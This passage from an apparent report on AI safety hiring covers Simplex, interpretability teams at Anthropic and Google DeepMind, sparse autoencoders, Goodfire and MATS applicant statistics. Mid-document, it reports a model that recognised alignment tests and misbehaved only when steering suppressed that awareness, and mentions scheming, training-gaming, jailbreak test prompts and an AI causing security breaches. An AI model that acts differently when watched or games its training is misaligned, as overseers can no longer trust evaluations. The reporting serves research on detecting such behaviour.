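In 2024 Simplex was just its two founders, whose early research the PIBBSS affiliate programme had supported. That year it wrote in a crowdfunding appeal that it was "rate-limited by just being two people" and asked for money to hire two research scientists and two engineers for a year. It had received a seed donation from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and a promise of $30,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

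By the summer of 2025, the Astera Institute, a private foundation in Emeryville, California, was paying for Simplex to expand, and by 2026 new researchers were joining as Astera employees. Simplex leads the safety part of Astera's programme on neuroscience and AI and has a second team in London. Astera puts its endowment at more than $3 billion, so these posts probably depend less on the next grant than those at Timaeus, although they still depend on one foundation's continued support. Simplex's research has also received money from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a UK AI Security Institute grant that OpenAI financed.

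Simplex does not seem to publish a staff list. The February 2026 paper on factored representations lists nine people, seven of them affiliated with Simplex, and Xavier Poncini, who worked on the September study of language models, brings the count to eight. The group grew to that size from two people in about two years, and is now close to the ten full-time equivalents that MIRI's agent foundations work had at the end.

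In 2026, Simplex advertised a *Research Scientist* position at $140,000 to $200,000 a year, and Astera advertised a *Senior Research Scientist* position, leading research and directing junior colleagues, at $180,000 to $400,000. Astera's maximum was about twice that of Timaeus.

Simplex wanted scientists who could "do rigorous mathematics and get their hands dirty with real models and data". Applicants needed depth in at least one quantitative field, such as physics, mathematics or neuroscience. A doctorate was typical but not required. Simplex preferred applicants with extensive machine-learning experience and experience in interpretability. Riechers would have had neither when he started, since by his own account he had paid little attention to neural networks until they began to work so well. Simplex encouraged people with unusual backgrounds to apply, but a physicist straight from a university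 would probably have been at a disadvantage.

Simplex also supports people outside its staff. Piotrowski did his research as a MATS fellow supervised by Shai, and Levinson, an independent researcher, received a scholarship and computing time from Simplex. XOR Labs in London appeared as another employer in 2026, when three of the four researchers on the study of interacting agents, including the former PIBBSS affiliate Fernando Rosas, listed it as an affiliation. Shallow Review's *Representation structure and geometry* estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 people work full-time on the shapes of networks' internal representations. This includes university groups that do not use computational mechanics, so there are fewer posts for specialists in it.

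## 2022–2026: the rise and swings of interpretability hiring

ARC, Timaeus and Simplex were small employers. AI companies paid interpretability researchers much more, but the kind of researcher they wanted depended on which method looked promising at the time. Anthropic's interpretability team estimated in *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) that the whole field had perhaps 50 full-time positions. The team had 17 people. It had hired ten in 2023 and was still hiring, so if nobody had left, it had at most seven members at the end of 2022.

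### 2023: scientists from any field

Most of the early team had come from other fields, and in July 2023 Anthropic was looking for more people like them. Candidates for its *Research Scientist, Interpretability* post needed a strong record of research "in any field", some previous work on interpretability and familiarity with Python. The salary was $280,000 to $600,000 a year.

A physicist or mathematician could therefore apply without a career in machine learning. Everyone on the team wrote code, ran experiments and interpreted the results rather than proving theorems, and Anthropic wanted people comfortable with "messy experimental science". An experimental physicist would probably have found this easier than a logician from MIRI.

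Anthropic also warned that it planned to hire only a few people over the next two or three months and would then probably slow hiring while the team settled. But by the following April, the team expected to grow substantially through 2024 and into 2025.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The main reason for this growth was the sparse autoencoder, which tries to separate the features that a network stores in superposition. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer list f, then rebuilds x from that list:

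f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column d_i of W_d is a learned direction, and the entry f_i measures how strongly that direction is present. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i ‖d_i‖

The first term penalises a poor copy of x. The second penalises descriptions that use many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between the two.

In the pentagon from the toy model of superposition, for example, five features share two dimensions, so x is a pair of numbers. Suppose the autoencoder has learned the five corners as directions of length 1, and only feature 1 is active. The overlaps of x with the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. If the encoder multiplies them by 1.45 and subtracts 0.45, the first entry of f is 1 and ReLU leaves the other four at about 0.

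x can also be described exactly as 1.62 times the sum of the two neighbouring directions. The entries of f would then add up to 3.24 instead of 1, making the penalty more than three times as large, so training favours the description with one active direction.

Without the factor ‖d_i‖, training could halve the penalty without changing the copy, by doubling every direction and halving every entry of f. Anthropic had previously forced every direction to have length 1, and regarded the switch to the new penalty as its most important improvement since *Towards Monosemanticity*, its 2023 paper on the method.

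The penalty also makes the readings too low. For a single feature with a direction of length 1 and true strength s, a reading of f gives a loss of (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets a reading of 0.9. Anthropic listed this shrinkage among the problems it still had to work on.

A larger λ gives shorter descriptions but worse copies. Anthropic measured this on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer, using autoencoders with 131,072 directions:

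| λ | Average number of active directions | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| 5 | 33 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

The last column measures how well the model predicts text when it uses the rebuilt activations, and 100% would mean no damage. With nine active directions, a person can read the whole description, but it leaves out a good deal that the model uses.

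Jack Lindsey, a member of the team, also tested whether the learned directions affect the model's predictions. He set the strength of one direction to zero, or doubled it, and measured how much worse the predictions became. They worsened significantly more than would be expected by chance. These were preliminary results from a small model, but they suggest that the directions play a role in the model's computation as well as making sense to people.

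### 2024: "primarily an engineering challenge"

Each autoencoder in the table trained on about 800 million activations. Training compute is proportional to the number of directions times the number of training steps, so increasing both tenfold takes a hundred times as much compute. By April 2024 Anthropic had trained autoencoders with millions of directions.

That month Anthropic was advertising on its site for a *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, and said that superposition had gone from an open research question to "primarily an engineering challenge". It wanted significant software engineering experience and listed large-scale machine learning, GPUs and operating-system internals among the extras. Typical projects included collecting activations at large scale and planning for hardware failures. The advertisement did not require a research record or mention mathematics.

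This advertisement was Anthropic's least favourable to theorists. Superposition had been among the most mathematical problems in interpretability, involving phase changes and regular polyhedra, but the team that had studied it most closely now thought progress depended mainly on computing and software.

The growing team also needed managers. In *Team Manager, Interpretability*, Anthropic offered $320,000 to $485,000 and required at least two years of management experience. Technical experience was only a bonus, because a separate technical lead would set the research direction. Anthropic wrote that "few things can accelerate this work more than great managers," but that line alone is weak evidence of the need, since the engineer's advertisement had almost the same sentence about "great infrastructure". However, the team had three subteams by then, and Anthropic sought two managers at once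 in *Research Manager, Interpretability*.

Some people on the team still thought like physicists. In the April update, Tom Henighan compared superposition to caloric, a weightless fluid that scientists once believed carried heat. Caloric does not exist, but Sadi Carnot used the idea to derive the cycle that still underlies the theory of heat engines. Henighan thought that experiments might well disprove superposition too, but that the idea could still lead to practical safety results.

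Google DeepMind also prioritized sparse autoencoders. In April 2024 it described its interpretability team's two main goals as scaling them to larger models and doing more basic science on them. The second goal left some room for theory, but both depended on the same method.

### 2025: sparse autoencoders disappoint

Google DeepMind's team then tested whether autoencoders were useful for a practical task, recognising harmful intent in a user's prompt. The simplest way to do this is with a *linear probe*, which computes

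w · x + c

from the activations x and classifies the prompt as harmful if the result is positive. Researchers fit w and c to labelled examples. A sparse probe does the same with a few entries of f instead of the whole of x.

The prompts came with various jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) ran their hardest test on jailbreaks that were not in the probes' training data. They expected sparse probes to do better than ordinary ones on this test. If most of the harmful training prompts involve role-play, for example, an ordinary probe may partly learn to detect role-play, whereas a probe that uses only a few readable features has less opportunity to make this mistake.

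Instead, linear probes were nearly perfect, and the sparse probes did worse. One likely reason is that an autoencoder's features have many false negatives. A feature that seems to mean "harmful request" will be zero on some harmful requests, and a probe that uses only a few features then has little other information. The team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also compared probes built on autoencoders with simpler ones. The autoencoders at first looked good at finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods achieved similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the autoencoder probes did not consistently beat the simpler ones even under difficult conditions. This confirmation is not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel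 Nanda, who by then worked at Google DeepMind, took part in both projects. Both projects also tested tasks with labelled examples, where probes are strongest.

These findings weakened the case for hiring many engineers to train autoencoders, but they did not create demand for theorists. Google DeepMind recruited for applied interpretability, as a post listed in *GDM Interp Progress Updates* shows.

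### What became of Apollo's team

Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for signs of deception, once had an interpretability team. Apollo Research (2024) reported in its first-year review that the team had published three papers. One improved the training of sparse autoencoders. The other two, one conceptual and one experimental, approached interpretability through the loss landscape, which is also the subject of singular learning theory. The team planned to continue fundamental research and start developing tests for deception based on a model's internals.

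*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., January 2025) surveyed what the field had yet to solve. Six of its authors worked at Apollo Research. By May 2026 Apollo no longer listed an interpretability team. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* described teams for scheming, monitoring and governance, and Apollo was hiring for the first two in London and San Francisco. The scheming team studies questions such as whether reinforcement learning on longer tasks makes models more misaligned.

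Several of the researchers found similar work elsewhere. Lee Sharkey, who co-founded Apollo and was its chief strategy officer, now leads a team at Goodfire, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*. Goodfire continued the work on parameter decomposition that the group had begun at Apollo, and published the stochastic version in June 2025. Stefan Heimersheim, who has a doctorate in astronomy from Cambridge, moved from Apollo to FAR.AI, another AI safety organisation, and then to Google DeepMind in 2026, according to FAR.AI's *Stefan Heimersheim*.

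The end of the team therefore moved some of the field's more mathematical research from a safety organisation to a startup with investors and customers, but these people stayed in interpretability.

### December 2025: the pragmatic turn

Around the start of December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It would instead work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and judge methods by how well they do on concrete tasks, an approach it called pragmatic interpretability. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* urges other researchers to do the same.

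The main example was a problem Anthropic had met with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but only because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and calculated the difference between the model's activations on them:

v = a_test − a_real

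They then ran the model again and subtracted a multiple of this vector from its activations:

a′ = a − αv

The model misbehaved in about 8% of cases when a simple subtraction from its activations partly suppressed its sense of being in a test. Changing activations can also cause misbehavior directly, and Google DeepMind acknowledged that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the subtraction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) called the subtraction "incredibly stupid" and said that years of work towards near-complete understanding had been useless for this problem.

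Google DeepMind's team changed course partly because models now showed signs of scheming and of gaming their training, which made them more interesting to study. Researchers could also train a hidden goal into a model and check whether a colleague who did not know the goal could find it. The team wanted its work to pay off within about ten years and gave extra weight to the possibility that human-level AI would arrive within two to five.

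It was also disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. Autoencoders still had a large approximation error, which showed no sign of going away. Language models had become harder to reverse-engineer, because an agent that uses tools over many steps carries out a far more complicated computation than a model that predicts a single token.

Another obstacle is *self-repair*. Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, but a later head adds 2 if the first is missing. Removing the first head then lowers the score by only 1, and a researcher would underestimate its normal contribution by two thirds. Many of the experiments that circuits researchers rely on remove parts this way.

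Nanda thought he had learned little in the first half of 2024, when his team was trying to improve its autoencoders' accuracy and sparsity scores. No one knew what a slightly better score meant for understanding the model. He learned much more once the team asked what autoencoders were good for. They are useful when a researcher does not know what to look for, and have helped uncover hidden goals and signs of planning. Probes and simple subtraction work better when the researcher already has a concept in mind.

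The new way of working suits few theorists. Google DeepMind's researchers try the simplest method first and add complexity only if it fails. They still follow their curiosity, but they aim to stop after two weeks and look for a concrete task to test their findings on. A mathematician who needs a year to find the right definition would struggle to work this way. But the team values people who can test hypotheses about a complicated system without knowing the answer in advance, which favors experimental scientists.

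### The case for full understanding

Google DeepMind called full reverse-engineering one bet among several, but wanted to judge it by the same practical results as everything else. Defenders of the ambitious approach can object most strongly to that standard, because a method meant for future systems may help little with the tasks researchers can score today.

One of Google DeepMind's own warnings supports them. A lie detector could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception if it only catches a model when the model explicitly thinks about lying. A complete account of how the model reaches its answers should not have this gap. But nobody has such an account for a large model, whereas the flawed detector already exists.

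Anthropic did not abandon the goal. In the January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, it still described mechanistic understanding as "the most robust way to make advanced systems safe". Since 2023 it had found millions of features in one of its production models and traced how another reasons in several steps and plans ahead. What it wanted from scientists had hardly changed:

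| Date | Post | Main requirements | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Scientist | Research in any field, some interpretability work, Python | $280,000–600,000 |
| April 2024 | Engineer | Software engineering, Python | $280,000–520,000 |
| April 2024 | Team manager | Two years of management | $320,000–485,000 |
| January 2026 | Scientist | Research in any field, some interpretability work, Python | $315,000–560,000 |

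In January 2026, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* listing gave the same salary range as its listing for scientists. The maximum for scientists had once been $80,000 higher. Anthropic had no openings for interpretability managers that month but was still hiring engineers and scientists. A theorist's chances of joining had probably changed little since 2023, except that more people now had the interpretability experience Anthropic asked for.

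Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had studied individual neurons at OpenAI and had long been pessimistic, made the boldest defence of full understanding. In October 2026 he published a post arguing that researchers had misread networks that only looked tangled. He had re-examined a neuron that responds to both cars and cats in InceptionV1, the image classifier from the first circuits articles. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he concluded that the neuron responds to a V shape found in both, rather than having two unrelated meanings.

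Goodfire also made the argument for language models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire researchers removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations from a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token, and the loss rose by just 2.9%. They also found that most neurons became active in one kind of context for one reason.

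If this is right, it removes one of Google DeepMind's objections, that autoencoders only approximate the activations. Neurons are the network's own parts, so a description that includes all of them has no approximation error. Researchers might then need autoencoders much less. But the figures are only evidence that few neurons matter at a time and that each has a recognisable role. Explaining how thousands of them together produce an answer is a much larger task.

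Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's post little more than a hunch. ARC's Jacob Hilton thought it gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. He wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models; his own team could not fully explain a network with 432 parameters. testingthewaters praised Goodfire's work but recalled that one of the original aims of interpretability was to anticipate dangerous behavior in new situations. A neuron that seems to have a single role on ordinary text could have another on prompts that nobody has tried.

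### Goodfire and the money behind it

Cammarata and Sharkey could pursue such ambitious research partly because Goodfire was well funded. Less than a year after its founding, the company raised $50 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures (Goodfire, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, 2025). That was about seven times what MIRI expected to spend in 2025. Anthropic also invested, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making neural networks understandable.

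In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). Goodfire sells tools for finding faults in models during training and after release. One early customer, Prima Mente, had built a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments. Goodfire found that the model relied mainly on the fragments' length, a sign of the disease that had not appeared in the scientific literature.

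After raising more than $200 million in total, Goodfire advertised research scientist jobs in San Francisco at $200,000 to $400,000 a year. In London, where Sharkey works, the range was £150,000 to £300,000, according to the Effective Altruism opportunities board. Goodfire's lowest salary in San Francisco matched the highest that Timaeus offered in April 2026.

Much of the hiring had little to do with research. startup.jobs listed 25 vacancies at Goodfire, including a machine-learning engineer, the head of a business area and a recruiter for sales and marketing staff. The total therefore overstates demand for researchers, and demand for theorists was smaller still. Goodfire was also recruiting someone to run its training organisation because, according to its *Research Lead, Training*, it now develops and deploys its own models. That person would lead research on using interpretability to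 guide training, but would also have to deliver finished models.

Sharkey's team is probably the best place at Goodfire for a theory-inclined researcher, since parameter decomposition involves hard mathematical questions about what counts as a part of a network. According to its website, Goodfire's staff also includes professors on leave, founding members of the interpretability teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and engineers from companies such as Palantir.

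### OpenAI turns to Goodfire

In the summer of 2026, staff at OpenAI were struggling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times. OpenAI explored buying the startup for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. That was at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Goodfire reportedly declined the offer because it thought it could do more good independently.

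On November 16 OpenAI instead named Goodfire, along with METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, as one of four outside groups that would assess its models from within the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Goodfire's interpretability researchers will examine the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the help but thought it looked much like contract work.

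Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. OpenAI's agreement was still good news for people looking for interpretability work, because a leading laboratory now wanted interpretability researchers to help with its current training runs. It was less promising for theorists. Timaeus had long hoped to monitor training with singular learning theory, but the agreement is for Goodfire's existing platform, and the work mainly requires people who can find a fault in a large model while it is still training.

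## 2024–2026: what applicant data and employer interviews show

Vacancies at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire show what a few large employers asked for, but not what the rest of the field wanted or how many people were competing for places. MATS has collected evidence on both because it needs to know whom to train. It has twice interviewed people who hire AI safety researchers, and detailed figures are available on its applicants and fellows.

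### Little demand for Connectors in 2024

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS held 31 interviews with senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and others. The interviews lasted 30 minutes to two hours. The interviewees spoke anonymously, and MATS published its own summary of their views instead of individual answers.

MATS sorted researchers into three types. Connectors link theory to experiment and start new agendas. Iterators run experiments quickly and use the results to choose the next ones, usually within an existing agenda. Amplifiers understand the research but mainly manage people and projects.

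Safety teams at the large AI companies most wanted experienced Iterators, because they had a long backlog of experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators. Most had formed around one founder's ideas and needed people to test those ideas, so a second Connector was of little use. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most needed Amplifiers. University researchers valued Connectors more than the other groups did, but they too mainly wanted Iterators. Many interviewees asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers and one or two Connectors.

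Many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes. MATS concluded that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced Connectors and decided to favour Iterators in its own selection. Most organisations would still have made an exception for a Connector with a strong record of good ideas.

One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. If every new organisation needs one person with a new agenda, the field could badly need such people even though no existing organisation would hire them. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about founding organisations. The objection is a good one about the field's needs, but it is less useful to job seekers. Someone with a new agenda needs a funder to earn a salary from it, and the funders of independent researchers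 whom MATS interviewed also preferred proposals within a few established directions.

Low demand for Connectors is also only indirect evidence about demand for theorists, because a Connector is not the same as a pure theorist. MATS gave ARC's Paul Christiano as one example of a Connector, and it noted that most Connectors know enough to design and run experiments. Its examples of Iterators included Neel Nanda, a mathematician by training. A mathematician who joins ARC to prove theorems within Christiano's agenda fits neither type well. MATS's remark that there were few openings for theoretical research detached from current AI methods is more direct evidence, since agent foundations is largely research of that kind.

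### A forecast that Connectors will matter more

John Teichman interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in the last quarter of 2025. They mostly discussed technical research. MATS chose the organisations, and Teichman described the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

Employers still strongly preferred Iterators. But most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. They also expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, and more people with research taste (the ability to pick promising questions and drop bad ones). In 2024, interviewees had made conflicting predictions.

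Suppose a researcher spends one day choosing a question and four days running the experiment. If AI makes the experiment ten times faster, the project takes 1.4 days instead of five. Choosing the question then takes up 71% of the time instead of 20%, so skill at choosing matters much more.

Organisations won't necessarily hire more Connectors, because one good Connector directing many AI agents might do the work of a whole team. Some laboratories also wanted a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or an Iterator with exceptional taste, and these roles are unlikely to suit someone who dislikes experiments. Theoretical work is also at risk of automation, as the AI-generated counterexample to ARC's conjecture showed.

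When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman replied that he had not formally checked. He thought the three types were still useful but that the emphasis was shifting. He suggested looking again in two years. The forecast runs until late 2027, so it is too early to say whether the posts will appear.

### What MATS fellows worked on

MATS's paid fellowships also count as demand. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports 63 fellows. About 28 of them (44%) worked on interpretability and about five (8%) on agent foundations. Another 3% worked on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification.

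MATS then tried to reduce the share of interpretability. It planned for 35% in summer 2024. According to MATS, that cohort had about 90 fellows, so the plan still meant about 32 people in interpretability, slightly more than before. For winter 2024–25, MATS cut the share again in favour of evaluations and of oversight and control, which is research on supervising AI systems that might misbehave. *MATS mentor selection*, written mainly by Daniel Filan, reported that 87 would-be mentors had asked for 223 fellows, when MATS expected to take only 80. Relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied became mentors.

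For later cohorts, the best guide is the list of posters that fellows presented at the end, which MATS (2025) and MATS (2026) grouped by subject:

| Cohort | Fellows | Interpretability | Agent foundations or "agency" | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 44% | 8% | Fellows |
| Summer 2024 | About 90 | 35% | – | Plan for fellows |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 15% (11 of 71) | 13% (9 of 71) | Posters |
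| Winter 2026 | 87 | 31% (17 of 54) | 11% (6 of 54) | Posters |

The rise in agent foundations is probably smaller than it looks, because "agency" is a wider category that includes cooperation between AI systems and the learning of human values. Of the nine agency posters in summer 2025, about five were mainly mathematical, and the rest were about language models, including how they negotiate with weaker opponents. One of the mathematical posters proposed foundations for a theory of agents that form coalitions, and another extended planning methods to decision rules other than maximising expected value.

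The interpretability category is broad too. Several of the winter 2026 projects studied the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and this work takes much less mathematics than work on superposition or singular learning theory. A poster can have several authors, and some fellows presented more than one poster, so these percentages are not shares of people.

MATS's mentors have moved from theory towards experiments. According to MATS, the share of fellows with a strong Connector disposition seems to have fallen, though their number has probably risen as cohorts have grown. One mentor saw few projects at a recent poster session that even aimed at a deep understanding of intelligence. He blamed incentives, saying that fellows' careers gain most from projects that others can quickly recognise as successes.

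### The odds for theory applicants

For summer 2026 there are figures on applicants as well as fellows. Applicants could choose any number of five tracks, including theory and empirical research. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the following numbers:

| Stage | Chose theory | Chose empirical |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 687 | 1,683 |
| Passed the first screen | 600 | 1,592 |
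| Reached review by mentors | 229 | 638 |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 75 | 147 |
| Received an offer | 36 (5.2%) | 107 (6.4%) |

The website with these figures lists no author or publisher, but the analysis almost certainly comes from MATS or someone working for it. It draws on private applications and mentors' ratings from five cohorts, and it recommends changes for the next selection round. MATS also tells applicants that it selects about 4–7% of them, which fits the overall rate of 5.7% in the analysis.

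The difference between 5.2% and 6.4% could easily be due to chance. At the empirical rate, 687 applicants would have received about 44 offers instead of 36.

The overlap between tracks is a bigger problem. MATS made 126 offers, of which 107 went to people who had chosen the empirical track and 19 to everyone else. At least 17 of the 36 theory applicants with offers must therefore have chosen the empirical track as well, and some or all of them may have received offers to do experiments. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an applicant for the autumn round describes choosing both tracks, which they thought was typical of people interested in technical work.

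Theory applicants seem to have been good enough but to have had fewer places open to them. Of the theory applicants who reached the mentors, 33% made it onto a ranked list, compared with 23% of empirical applicants. But only 48% of the ranked theory applicants received offers, compared with 73% of the ranked empirical applicants. The overlap makes this explanation uncertain too.

Theorists who also chose the empirical track faced a scoring formula that gave mathematics little weight:

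score = 0.50 R + 0.35 T + 0.15 S

T = 0.50 M + 0.30 E + 0.20 Q

R stands for research skills, S for soft skills, M for machine-learning engineering, E for software engineering and Q for mathematics. Mathematics therefore makes up 7% of the total (0.35 × 0.20), and the two kinds of engineering together make up 28%.

The formula also multiplied R by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was far from the research they wanted to do. If each skill is scored out of 10, a mathematician with 8 for research would lose 1.6 points this way, more than twice the 0.7 points a perfect mathematics score is worth. Interpretability mentors did give mathematics a good deal of weight, but they ranked only the applicants who reached them.

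Applicants to earlier cohorts faced a similar obstacle, a timed coding test. Over three cohorts, high scores predicted admission but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. This may be partly because mentors rated only admitted applicants, most of whom had probably done well on the test. Still, the analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it, which should help applicants who are better at proofs than at fast programming.

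Even 36 places would not be equivalent to many permanent jobs. At ten weeks each, they would provide about seven person-years of work, before any extensions, compared with MIRI's ten a year. MATS (2026) has gone from two to three cohorts a year, so its annual total could exceed MIRI's, but only if most of these offers are for theory.

The theory track covers more than mathematics. For autumn 2026, MATS wanted mathematicians, theoretical physicists, formal philosophers and economic theorists, among others. Its mentors' subjects included ARC's research, belief-state geometry, AI welfare, and Abram Demski's agent foundations research on when one learning system should come to trust another.

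For winter 2027, MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 34 research groups or mentors under the empirical track and six under theory. Four of the six are also on the empirical list. The other two are ARC and Richard Ngo, who wants a theory of intelligence that can describe how agents model, threaten and merge with one another.

### Many juniors and few people to supervise them

Competition has increased for everyone. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that the number of people who completed an application rose from 878 for winter 2024–25 to 2,210 for summer 2026. The share with a doctorate rose from 20% for summer 2024 to 28% for winter 2026. It was 8% for summer 2026, but that cohort's education categories add up to 75%, so missing answers may explain much of the drop.

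*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring evidence collected in April 2026, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships that year. That is three to four times the estimated 620 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety in 2025. Some people will complete more than one fellowship, and others will return to a degree or a university post. Even so, the field would have to grow extremely fast to employ most of them. Many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so plenty of capable people don't get in.

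Teichman found that the main constraint for technical organisations was a shortage of senior people. A senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before quality suffers, even if there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who can work independently from the start, and Resolution also prefers experienced staff. To judge candidates, organisations rely most on having worked with them or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague. Employers told Teichman that ordinary academic references are of little use, which puts mathematicians coming from universities at a disadvantage. Some employers also found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

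In an interview with Jacob Haimes, Ryan Kidd of MATS also called mentorship the main bottleneck, but said that at least 100 mentors, and perhaps 150, had met MATS's standard without getting a place. In summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors and MATS took 57, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. There seem to be enough researchers willing to supervise a fellow for ten weeks while MATS pays the stipend, but far fewer organisations can offer a junior researcher a salary and a supervisor for several years.

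It is unclear how many theorists get such jobs. MATS (2026) reports that 80% of the fellows who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, but this figure covers fellows in every subject, from agent foundations to policy. Another part of the selection analysis uses a survey that 123 alumni answered, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond.

None of these sources gives the number of people who want a permanent theoretical post in AI safety, or the number of such posts. They also don't show what happened to people who had hoped to work on agent foundations before MIRI gave it up. MATS could supply some of the missing data by reporting how many of the 36 theory applicants with offers did theory, and where they were working a year later.

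## Would these researchers have worked on agent foundations?

MATS counts people by track, so its figures can't show whether anyone gave up agent foundations for interpretability. Career histories can show this for the few people who have made theirs public.

### Where MIRI's theorists went

Shortly before the agent foundations team left, MIRI listed five agent foundations researchers on its website, as well as two research associates with jobs elsewhere. Three other people who did research at MIRI have published what they did next.

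| Person | Role at MIRI | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant | Agent foundations | Agent foundations |
| Abram Demski | Agent foundations | Agent foundations |
| Sam Eisenstat | Agent foundations | Agent foundations |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Agent foundations | Human genetics |
| Benya Fallenstein | Agent foundations | Unknown |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Research associate | Alignment theory |
| Stuart Armstrong | Research associate | Co-founded a company, Aligned AI |
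| Evan Hubinger | Research fellow | Theory and experiments at Anthropic |
| Edward Kmett | Researcher | Software at Groq, which makes AI chips |
| Peter Barnett | Technical alignment | AI governance, still at MIRI |

Nobody in the table is known to have moved to interpretability or SLT. Three of the five agent foundations staff stayed in the field, and Kosoy kept working on theory.

Hubinger came closest to making such a move. After three years at MIRI, he wanted to be closer to current models, and he wrote in *Why I'm joining Anthropic* that he would split his time between theory and experiments. He admired Anthropic's circuits research but expected to spend much of his time on his own conceptual agenda. He chose to leave while MIRI still had a job for him. When a reader asked what MIRI could do better, he said it should hire more researchers and that its hiring standard was too high.

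Benson-Tilsen now works on human intelligence enhancement at the Berkeley Genomics Project. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?*, he spent seven years on alignment and concluded that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve it. He has not given up on the problem, and has written that ten geniuses in a basement could in principle solve it. He hopes that genetics will eventually produce more such people.

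Those who stayed in agent foundations had to find their own money. A supporter trying to set the team up elsewhere commented on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that a separate home might be healthier, because the researchers could raise funds and choose their research freely. Such a home was slow to appear. The new Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for several former MIRI members but received relatively little, and most of them kept applying separately. Longterm Wiki, which copies the fund's records, lists $103,000 for Eisenstat's research in 2024, about what Timaeus paid one scientist for a year. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) also lists AFFINE, for technical research. Demski was still independent when MATS listed him as a mentor for 2026, before he joined the new team at Resolution.

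Ten people are a very small sample, and not a random one. MIRI's list was incomplete, and Hubinger, Kmett and Barnett are in the table only because they or their employers described their moves. Kmett wrote that he had worked "around the edges" of MIRI's research, so he may never have done agent foundations. The sample also leaves out the 36 interns and summer fellows of 2018, who had invested less in the subject than the permanent staff. Some of them may well have gone into interpretability. But there is no sign that the people who lost agent foundations posts found new ones in interpretability.

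### Where the newer researchers came from

The other way to look for substitution is to start with mathematicians and physicists who now do interpretability or learning theory. Neel Nanda, Adam Jermyn, Josh Batson, Stefan Heimersheim, Paul Riechers and the four founders of Timaeus are nine such researchers whose backgrounds are public.

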